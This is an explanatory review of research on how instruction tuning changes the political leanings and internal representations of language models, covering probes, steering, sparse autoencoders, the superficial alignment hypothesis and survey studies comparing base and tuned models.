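# How instruction tuning changes the political representations inside language models

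## What is compared, and what could instruction tuning have changed?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train the network on a vast body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows requests, and the assistant often handles politics differently. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the words "Medicare for All would" to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. The base model continued by predicting a disaster for the American people, while the assistant explained what the proposal was.

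Both versions share the same early training, so the difference between them must come from the later training. That training might have added something new, such as an internal feature for even-handed prose, weakened something already there, or left the political content in place and changed how the model uses it in its answers. These possibilities look alike if we examine only the answers. The distinction matters because a partisan signal that remains in the network is presumably easier to bring back than one that training has erased.

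### From base model to tuned model

The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full record of how it trains its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At each step the network predicts the next token of a document, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining is followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then by a shorter stage on long documents. The next-token objective does not itself favour any political view. To predict party platforms, newspaper columns and forum quarrels well, a network must be able to continue each in its own voice.

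Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but uses training examples that each contain a request and a response for the network to imitate. Preference optimization comes next, using pairs of responses to the same request, with a judgment of which is better. In the older method, which uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program can check,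 such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.

"Instruction tuning" strictly means supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions, but people commonly use it for the whole sequence of training steps that turns a base model into the tuned model. These steps vary between models. According to Tam, Llama 3.1 went through several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and DPO, with no reinforcement learning, while the Olmo 3 assistants went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. The sequence is short compared with base training. For example, base training took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and post-training took about nine.

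A tuned model also takes its input in a particular format. The chat template turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with markers that show who is speaking and where a turn ends. These markers differ between models. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Japanese model that uses a dedicated token as the separator. According to *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), Qwen 2.5 opens and closes each turn with special tokens, Llama 3.1 puts the speaker's role inside a header, Mistral encloses the user's request in bracketed tags, and DeepSeek's 7B chat model labels the two speakers in plain words.

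The chat template complicates any comparison with a base model, because base models differ in what their training data included. The Qwen3 base checkpoints in *DUET* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, come with a chat template. Llama 3.1 8B has no pretrained template tokens, so *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used a template written in ordinary words. A researcher who gives the base model a bare sentence and the tuned model a templated one has changed both the weights and the input. Running both models on both kinds of input helps separate the two effects, provided the base model can handle the template.

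The base and tuned models can be compared directly because tuning starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps its architecture. A vector from a middle layer of one model therefore has the same number of dimensions as its counterpart in the other, and roughly the same coordinate system. Two models that start from different random weights have no such correspondence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, treats comparing them as a separate problem, which involves testing whether two sets of representations match after a rotation or similar transformation. The search for particular features that differ between two models is called model diffing.

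Some developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every stage of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from pretraining through reinforcement learning. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, uses 21 public checkpoints, with a base model, an SFT model and a further-trained model from each of seven families. Developers can also train several models from the same base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's Instruct version and with a version that the Allen Institute trained using SFT alone.

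However, a model labeled "base" may already have seen instructions or be able to chat. Olmo 3's midtraining data include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, and PLaMo 2 acquired some chat ability during pretraining. A comparison that starts from such a checkpoint understates the total effect of exposure to instructions. The published base model may also not be the one that was tuned. In the SmolLM2 family, which *Coopshift* includes, the listed parent of the SFT release is a different model. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, cannot be compared with its base because the base has not been released.

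### Activations, directions and three tools

A prompt enters the network as a row of tokens and passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer the network computes a vector for every token position, 4,096 numbers long in that model. This vector is the activation at that layer and position. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer adds to what it receives:

h(next layer) = h + attention output + MLP output

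Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

Each position in the model can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model produces its answer from the last position after the final layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that whatever the model computes at the word "abortion" therefore affects the answer only if later positions draw on it. Any description of what the model represents applies to a particular layer and position, so a study that looks in one place can miss a change in another.

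Many properties vary along a direction in this space. Moving the activation one way makes the text more formal, for example, or more Republican. Three tools depend on this linear picture, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

A linear probe turns a direction into a measurement. From labelled examples, a researcher fits a vector of weights w so that the score

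s = w · h

comes out high for one class and low for the other. (The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the results; most probes also add a constant.) The partisan probe in Tam's study comes from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, with party as the label, and positive scores mark Republican-leaning text. With thousands of dimensions to exploit, a probe can latch on to accidents of the data. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does.

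Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction and α is the strength of the push. The remaining layers process the altered vector, and the researcher judges the effect by the text the model produces. The probe's own score is not a useful measure of the effect, because arithmetic guarantees that it rises by α(w · d) in any model, whether or not the later layers use the change.

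Neither tool reveals what a direction is made of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, zᵢ is its activity on this input, and b is a constant. Training minimizes reconstruction error while keeping nearly all the zᵢ at zero. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at a time. Researchers guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most, so they can be wrong. Inserting the sum into the probe's formula splits a partisan score into contributions zᵢ(w · dᵢ), so researchers can see whether the score comes from policy talk or from something else, such as a tendency to number points. A crosscoder is a variant that learns one dictionary from two models at once.

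### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can recover information that a network doesn't use to produce its answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k, which the output copies. For the input 2, 3, 4, a probe recovers i + j = 5 from the first unit without error, but overwriting that unit with 100 would leave the output at 9.

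Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traced the problem to the procedure, since a researcher fits the probe after the model has finished training and nothing ties the probe's weights to the model's own computation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found the same gap in a large model, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke a truth probe into SAE features and ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 percent for random ones. The probe's direction did influence the model's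 behaviour, but many of the features it weighted heavily had little effect.

Sometimes an entire direction has little or no effect on the model's behavior. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable signal in a Gemma model's activations for whether a gain or loss was final or only on paper. The signal generalized to new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change how risky the model's choices were. None of these experiments concerns politics or compares a base model with its tuned version, but they set the standard of evidence for studies that do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

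Interventions can also mislead. If removing a feature has no effect, a redundant copy may have carried the information instead. Steering can change several features together, or affect the output through a path the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful steering experiment as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

### Three candidate answers

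Suppose a prompt on a contested issue produces a strongly partisan continuation from a base model and a mild one from its tuned version. Tuning may have created a new direction that now shapes the answer. It may have changed the activity along a stance direction that the base model already had. Or it may have changed the readout, the later computation that turns the represented stance into words. A made-up model with only two numbers in its activation shows how to distinguish these possibilities.

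The first number, x, represents political stance, with positive values leaning towards one party. The second, y, represents balanced register, the style of an answer that sets out several perspectives. The readout multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to give an output that measures how partisan the answer is. In the base model, the state (x, y) is (2, 0) and the readout weights are (1, 0), so the output is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. After tuning, the output is 0.5.

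Tuning may have reduced the activity along x. The state is then (0.5, 0), the weights are still (1, 0), and the output is 0.5. The base model's stance probe, which reads x, now gives 0.5. A push of +1 along x still raises the output by 1, as it did before tuning, because tuning did not change the path from x to the answer.

A weaker readout also gives an output of 0.5 if the state stays at (2, 0) and the weights are cut to (0.25, 0). The old probe still reads 2, but a push of +1 along x now raises the output by only 0.25.

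Tuning may instead have added a component, y, that offsets x. Suppose the state (x, y) is (2, 1.5) and the weights are (1, −1), so the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The old probe still gives 2, and adding 1 to x still raises the output by 1, so both tests give the same results as in the base model. Setting y to zero reveals the change, because the output returns to 2. If tuning had only lowered x or weakened its readout, y would already be zero and removing it would not change the output.

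| What tuning changed | Old stance probe reads | Push of +1 along stance adds | Output once y is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Activity along the old direction | 0.5 (lower) | 1 (same) | 0.5 (no change) |
| Readout of the old direction | 2 (same) | 0.25 (lower) | 0.5 (no change) |
| A new direction that offsets it | 2 (same) | 1 (same) | 2 (restored) |

A probe reading takes the least work of these measurements, but it doesn't distinguish a weaker readout from a counterweight. The changes can also combine. A state of (1, 0) with weights of (0.5, 0) also gives an output of 0.5. Here the probe reads 1 and the push adds 0.5, because activity and readout have both halved. With a state of (1, 0.5) and weights of (1, −1), removing y brings the output back only to 1. The remaining loss of 1 is due to tuning having weakened the stance itself.

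The counterweight case is also ambiguous. Since y was zero on this prompt, the base model would have output 2 whether its weights were (1, 0) or (1, −1). Steering the base model by +1 along y would distinguish the two, because the output would stay at 2 if the weight on y is 0 and fall to 1 if it is −1. If it falls, the base model already had the means to tone down an answer, and tuning only activated them for prompts of this kind. The direction y may not be new either. An encyclopedia article might activate it strongly in the base model even though a half-finished political slogan does not, so finding it inactive on a handful of prompts is not enough to call it new.

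Old probes can also mislead when tuning rotates the stance direction. If the direction and the readout both rotate by 60 degrees, for example, a state that extends 2 units along the new direction still produces an output of 2. But the old probe reads 2 × cos 60° = 1, so activity seems to have halved. A new probe fitted to the tuned model would expose the error. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can similarly list a rotated feature as a new one. Tam's probe comes from the tuned model, so Tam cautions against treating the base model's scores on it as partisan in their own right.

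In a real network, the readout is every layer above the one measured, including attention and MLPs, and it may not respond in proportion to a push. The conclusion can also depend on which layer is measured. If the middle layers stop passing a stance signal along, a researcher who measures below them finds the old activity and a changed readout, while one who measures above them finds reduced activity. Researchers therefore also swap parts between checkpoints, either by joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other (model stitching) or by copying single activations across (activation patching).

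### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Many of these studies test or assume the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the hypothesis after fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference optimization. Human judges found the resulting model's answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading assistant, in 43 percent of cases.

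The models in that comparison are long obsolete, but the safety result may still be relevant to political answers. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malevolent, with responses that partly or fully declined, and the tuned model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts. If so few examples help teach a model to decline such requests, a modest number of even-handed answers might help teach it to be neutral. This is only an analogy, because the experiment did not cover political stance.

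In the two-number model, if the hypothesis is right, we would expect x to survive tuning, and tuning to change the register y or how strongly the answer depends on x. The hypothesis is compatible with either change. A large new political direction, or the disappearance of the old one, would be evidence against it.

Critics have challenged the hypothesis with evidence about capabilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step question answering kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law, and that suitable post-training also helped models integrate new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the superficial part of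 alignment and add it to a base model. That part accounted for much of the effect of alignment, especially in safety and detoxification, but not all of it.

Part of the quarrel was about words. The original statement left "knowledge" and "capabilities" without a precise definition, and critics filled the gap in different ways. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis in terms of a quantity. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model's weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the weights at its disposal:

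C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once the pretrained weights are available. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score on the same test, but after post-training, going beyond about ten thousand bits made little difference. On this account, post-training makes a shorter program enough to reach abilities the model already has. Some of the drop in program length may instead be due to the post-training data, which included training material for that test.

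A change that takes little information to specify need not be at the end of the network. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted Olmo 3 7B through its output layer alone, they got neither short programs nor high accuracy. A small adjustment from tuning could act as easily in the layers where a stance direction first forms as in those that determine the wording. So even if the hypothesis is right about mathematics and translation, it doesn't establish where a political change would occur. Stance also doesn't fit neatly into the hypothesis's division between knowledge and format, because two models can hold the same facts about a policy and write in the same style, yet take different sides.

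## Do base models already lean the way their tuned versions do?

In most tests, base models score near the political centre and their tuned versions score to the left of it. Some base models lean left before tuning, though usually less than their tuned versions do. Others answer so erratically that a central score means little.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most chat models scored left of centre on most of the tests. The base models scored close to the centre, about where random answers would put them. Rozado called the base results inconclusive and raised the possibility that a lean acquired in pretraining might become visible only once a model has learned to answer questions, even if the tuning itself is politically neutral.

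In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model vote 100 times in a race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected nominees for the US presidency. The tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen1.5 72B chose Biden every time. The base version of Llama chose him 85 times, Mixtral 47 times and Qwen 100 times. Tuning therefore made a modest difference for Llama, a large one for Mixtral and no visible difference for Qwen.

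### Three families on a US voter survey

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent comparison. It tested the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The 2022 set has 46 items on subjects such as abortion, gun control and healthcare, and the model must support or oppose each proposal. Each version answered every item five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" listed first, and the researchers kept its most common answer.

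They then placed each set of answers on a scale computed from the human respondents' answers. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of answers on which people differ most. Here, low scores are Democratic and high scores are Republican. In 2022, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 | Leftward shift, 2024 | Conservative answers in 2022, base | Conservative answers in 2022, tuned |
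|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 46% | 20% |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26% | 17% |

The tuned models had similar scores, around −2.75 in 2022 and between −1.84 and −2.66 in 2024, when strong Democrats averaged −2.53. The base models' scores varied more. Most were within about a point of people who identify with neither party, but the Llama base model scored −1.73 in 2022, which is between weak and strong Democrats and more than 60 percent of the way from zero to its tuned score.

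Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced the partisan lean or substantially amplified it. The Llama result fits amplification, while the Qwen and Falcon results fit either explanation.

They also report that tuning made the models' positions more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance across items. It fell from 1.00 to 0.63 for Qwen, from 0.97 to 0.67 for Falcon and from 0.77 to 0.57 for Llama. The median voter scores 0.79, and strong partisans average 0.61. On this reading, the base models held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and tuning made their positions more like an ideology.

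However, when answers can take only two values, the variance depends entirely on the share p of conservative ones:

variance = 4p(1 − p)

The variance is 1 when the answers split evenly and falls as either side comes to dominate. A model that moves from an even split to 80 percent liberal answers must therefore score as more "consistent". Because the leftward shift itself lowers the variance, the drop is not separate evidence that tuning organized the model's positions.

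The standard prompt in this survey tells the model to pretend to be a US voter, and that instruction affects how tuned models answer. Aldahoul and colleagues also asked the tuned models to answer "as an LLM" and measured agreement between the two sets of answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for Qwen, 0.40 for Falcon and 0.32 for Llama, with refusals counted as changed answers. A tuned model's survey score therefore partly reflects how it plays a US voter, which may be why Aldahoul and colleagues describe their results as role-conditioned patterns.

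### A lean in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) addressed this question by examining training data. They sampled documents from the pretraining corpora of Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. For Olmo 3, they could also sample and label the SFT and DPO data.

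Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. For every right-leaning document, there were 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning ones in the pretraining corpora, about 6.3 in the SFT data and about 4.5 in the DPO data. The true ratios may be higher, because in validation tests the labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

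The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text is higher in the SFT data because right-leaning text declined more sharply. In Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, 3.84 percent of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.17 percent leaned right. In the SFT data, the figures were 2.27 and 0.36 percent, so the left-leaning share fell by about 40 percent and the right-leaning share by about 83 percent.

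To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice applications, the online questionnaires that match voters to parties, in seven European countries. Each statement appeared in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, with 12 different instructions, and the model answered each combination 30 times. That makes 2,160 answers per statement. Averaging them gave a score between −1 (always opposes) and 1 (always supports) on each of eight policy issues, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration policy. The training documents received comparable scores, from the numbers that support (S) and oppose (O) a policy:

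document stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, 2,697 of the sampled documents supported civil rights and minority protections and 887 opposed them, which gives a score of about 0.5.

The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its tuned checkpoints across the eight issues, but its stances were weaker, and two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern of stances also matched the training data, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 between the base model and its pretraining corpora, 0.96 between the SFT checkpoint and the SFT data, and 0.93 between the DPO checkpoint and the DPO data. The correlation for Falcon 2's base model was 0.88. Pythia's was only 0.66, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and many of its answers were invalid.

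Ceron and colleagues take this to mean that the model already matches the data by the end of pretraining. With only eight issues, the 95 percent intervals (0.59 to 0.98 around 0.91, and 0.80 to 0.99 around 0.96) are too wide to show whether the match improves after that. Olmo 3 is also the only model family they could follow through every stage.

### Can both findings be right?

Aldahoul and colleagues trace the lean mainly to post-training, while Ceron and colleagues find it in a base model. Both results could be right, because the teams studied different models, one using American survey items and the other European ones. The findings may not differ at all, because Ceron and colleagues report a correlation, which ignores what Aldahoul and colleagues measured.

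Take four made-up issues. On the first two, support is the left-leaning position, and on the last two it is the right-leaning one.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Average lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| Tuned model | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.60 |

The correlation between the two rows is exactly 1, but the tuned model leans four times as far. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves a correlation unchanged. A base model can therefore have the same pattern of stances as its tuned version and still score close to the centre.

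High correlations are also easier to get here than they might seem. Support counts as left-leaning on four of the eight issues and right-leaning on the other four. Any two sources that lean left on most issues will therefore have mostly positive scores on the first four and mostly negative scores on the others, so they will correlate strongly even if they disagree about which issues matter most. The pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a strong match between a model and its own training data is weak evidence that those particular data produced its stances. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on data with different political mixes.

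Aldahoul and colleagues kept only the most common answer to each item, so a base model that chose the liberal option 55 percent of the time on every item would get the same score as one that chose it 99 percent of the time. Qwen's conservative share still fell from 46 to 20 percent after tuning, which means that tuning reversed its usual answer on roughly a quarter of the items or more. Tuning therefore did more than strengthen the leanings Qwen's base model already had, since that alone would have left the score unchanged.

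A preference for one of the answer words could explain this. For example, a base model might have a pull of 2 units towards the word "Support" and a liberal lean of 1 unit. Its total would be 2 + 1 = 3 for a liberal policy and 2 − 1 = 1 for a conservative one. Both totals are positive, so the model would support both policies, and it would score in the middle on a test with equal numbers of each. If tuning raised the lean to 3 units, the total for a conservative policy would fall to 2 − 3 = −1. The model would then oppose conservative policies and still support liberal ones, so all of its answers would be liberal.

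Swapping the order of the options would not expose such a preference, because the model would favour the word wherever it appears. Averaging over statements and their reversals, as Ceron and colleagues did, would cancel most of the preference and leave the political lean. Neither team tested this explanation, but it shows that a small lean in a base model can look like a random mixture in one survey and a clear pattern in another.

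### Why base models are hard to survey

Reversed statements are also central to a third comparison. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral models on 89 statements taken from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Each statement appeared in its original form, reworded, and rewritten to express the opposite political view, with ten different lead-ins. For the statements of each side, they subtracted the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, and then combined the two sides:

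bias = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

Scores run from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and a model that agrees with everything scores zero. In all three families, the base models scored around zero and the tuned models scored further left. The most left-leaning model scored only about −0.5.

Yet the base scores near zero are averages over large swings between prompts. The Llama 2 7B base model scored moderately left when the lead-in asked for an opinion on the statement, but strongly right when the lead-in was "Please respond to the provided statement". The tuned version still scored left with the second lead-in. The base model's average seems to be central because different prompts shift its scores in different directions, rather than because its answers are moderate.

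A base model may follow a survey question with another survey question instead of an answer. In Rozado's tests, 42 percent of base model responses were invalid, compared with 11 percent for chat models. The valid base model responses were also harder to interpret. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the permitted answers and checked a sample by hand. Agreement between GPT-3.5 and the manual check, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for the chat models and 0.41 for the base models.

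Faulborn and colleagues dropped the responses that their classifier could not label with confidence, about a third of the dataset. The base models lost so many responses that their confidence intervals were much wider than those of the tuned models. Filtering also means that the score covers only the continuations that read like survey answers, which may differ politically from the rest.

Some base models favor whichever option comes first. Aldahoul and colleagues had planned to include Mistral Nemo but dropped it because its base version answered "Support" to every item when that option came first and "Oppose" to every item when that came first. Averaging the two orders would have made the model look perfectly centrist. For the three base models they kept, the most common answer was the same in both orders more than 85 percent of the time. Potter and colleagues found a milder order effect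 in the Llama 3 70B base model, whose 15 votes for Trump all came when his name was first.

Most of these faults push a base model's score towards the centre. If 40 percent of the answers a researcher accepts as valid are random, a true lean of 0.5 will be measured as 0.3. The comparisons therefore probably understate how far base models lean and overstate how much tuning moved them. The size of the error is unknown and must vary between models, so nobody can correct for it afterwards.

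Even if a base model's answers were perfectly coherent, its average score would be hard to interpret. A base model can write in many political voices, so an average near zero could come from mild text throughout or from strongly partisan text on both sides. A model that produces the second kind of text must represent partisan differences in some form, even though its average score doesn't show them.

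### Forced choice and open answers

Survey items that allow only "Support" or "Oppose" leave no room for an answer that sets out both sides, which many chat models give when they can. On the 2022 survey items, all 41 chat models that Aldahoul and colleagues scored landed on the Democratic side. The researchers also gave five other chat models political questions that US users had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three judge models rated 64 to 80 percent of the responses neutral, 17 to 30 percent liberal and 3 to 13 percent conservative. The lean was in the same direction as in the survey, but most responses took no side that the judges could agree on. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the questions differed and the judges agreed with one another only modestly (kappa 0.38).

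Potter and colleagues compared base and tuned models in both formats. Besides the vote, they asked open questions about Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics and scored the sentiment of the responses with a dictionary of positive and negative words. The table shows how much more positive the responses about Biden's policies were on average than those about Trump's, across the same three families.

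| Question about the candidate's policies | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| What they are | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Their positive impacts | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Their negative impacts | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The base models again leaned the same way as the tuned ones, and again less strongly. Warmth of wording is a rough measure of stance, since a neutral account of an unpopular policy may contain many negative words. But open answers can show differences of degree that votes miss. When both versions of Qwen1.5 72B choose Biden 100 times out of 100, the votes can't show whether one leans more strongly than the other.

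Researchers cannot convert between numeric ratings and open-ended answers by a fixed adjustment. When Faulborn and colleagues used a lead-in that asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the scores differed from the average of the open-ended prompts in no consistent direction. They recommend open-ended answers because people rarely ask a chatbot for a number. This is sensible advice for tuned models, but fewer of a base model's responses are usable in that format.

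The choice of format can reverse the apparent effect of tuning. Tuning made Llama 3.1 70B more partisan on the survey items, but it made the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's answer less partisan in Tam's Medicare for All example. Both effects could occur in the same model, because tuning may teach it to avoid taking sides when it can and to choose the liberal option more reliably when it has to choose. If so, the behaviour doesn't reflect a single change in "partisanship" that researchers could look for inside the network.

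### What the answers imply about the network

In the behavioural results, the base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Olmo 3 7B already gave left-leaning answers, so tuning did not create their lean from nothing. It is unclear whether the same is true of Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3. Their base versions scored near zero, which may mean that they had no lean or that the survey failed to detect it.

The results cannot show how the lean grew. Tuning could have increased activity along an existing stance direction, strengthened that direction's effect on the output, or added a new component. As in the earlier two-number model, any of these could produce the same survey answers.

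Rozado suggests that tuning merely brings out a lean from pretraining. If so, tuning would change the readout. The base model would already represent the liberal and conservative sides of a question and favour one of them, but this preference would not reliably determine whether it answered "Support" or "Oppose" until it was trained to answer questions. Researchers could test part of this explanation behaviourally by tuning a base model on questions with no political content, just enough for it to answer surveys coherently, and then giving it the political items. A strong lean would be hard to attribute to political content in the tuning data. If the model answered coherently but stayed near the centre, the lean of its fully tuned version would more likely come from the examples and preferences used in post-training.

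## Which stage of tuning moves political stance?

In the most detailed experiment on this subject, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved political stance early and strongly. Preference optimization on popular datasets usually moved it less, but could move it substantially when the preferred and rejected responses took opposite sides.

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant does not show which stage of tuning changed its political stance. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven such pairs on scenarios that set one country against another. After tuning, six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region, but the example responses, the preference data or later reinforcement learning could each have caused the shift.

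### Measuring drift

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the post-training themselves, so they could save checkpoints during training and change one dataset or algorithm at a time. They started from four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts from people in 75 countries, and left out purely factual ones.

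The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging these probabilities over answers and questions produced three numbers per topic that sum to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent of them.

Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers over a stage of training:

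M(stance) = probability at the end − probability at the start

If the neutral probability rises from 0.40 to 0.78, for example, M(neutral) is 0.38. We can't tell from the magnitude alone how often the final model is neutral, because the starting probability could have been anything up to 0.62. The three magnitudes for a topic sum to zero, apart from rounding, since any probability that one stance gains comes from the others.

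Drift time shows how early the change happens. It uses the highest or lowest value that the probability reaches during the stage, and counts the steps until the probability comes within the 95 percent confidence interval of that value:

drift time = steps needed / total steps in the stage

A drift time of 0.09 means that the probability got there after 9 percent of the training steps.

### SFT passes on the habits of its source

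Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on one of two datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, which the researchers identify as GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of instructions and responses that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The batch size and number of examples imply a run of about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so the change was nearly complete by about the first checkpoint and may have happened sooner. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16.

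These results match the stances in the training examples. The researchers retrieved the examples most similar to their test questions and classified them the same way. They found that 72.3 percent of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive. A model trained to follow instructions on another model's answers also learns how that model handles contested questions. A developer who chooses WildChat for its realistic requests might therefore also get GPT-3.5's reticence.

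Of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent resembled refusals and 38 percent gave a balanced answer. Both count as neutral here, although they could be quite different inside the network.

Bhatia and colleagues report that Alpaca models became more supportive across topics, which is also hard to interpret politically. Support for immigration is usually left-leaning and support for the death penalty is usually right-leaning, but a general tendency to agree would raise both. The result therefore fits agreeableness at least as well as ideology. The Olmo 3 examples that Ceron and colleagues examined differ because they favour one political side.

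### Why standard preference data change less

Bhatia and colleagues applied preference optimization to the SFT models with two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO). Unlike DPO, SimPO does not use a frozen reference model. It trains the model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the other response, by a fixed margin.

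They describe the resulting drift as minimal, but its size varies by topic. With UltraFeedback, none of the three methods moved any stance on abortion by more than 0.13. On climate action, PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. These changes are smaller than WildChat's effect on immigration but larger than Alpaca's.

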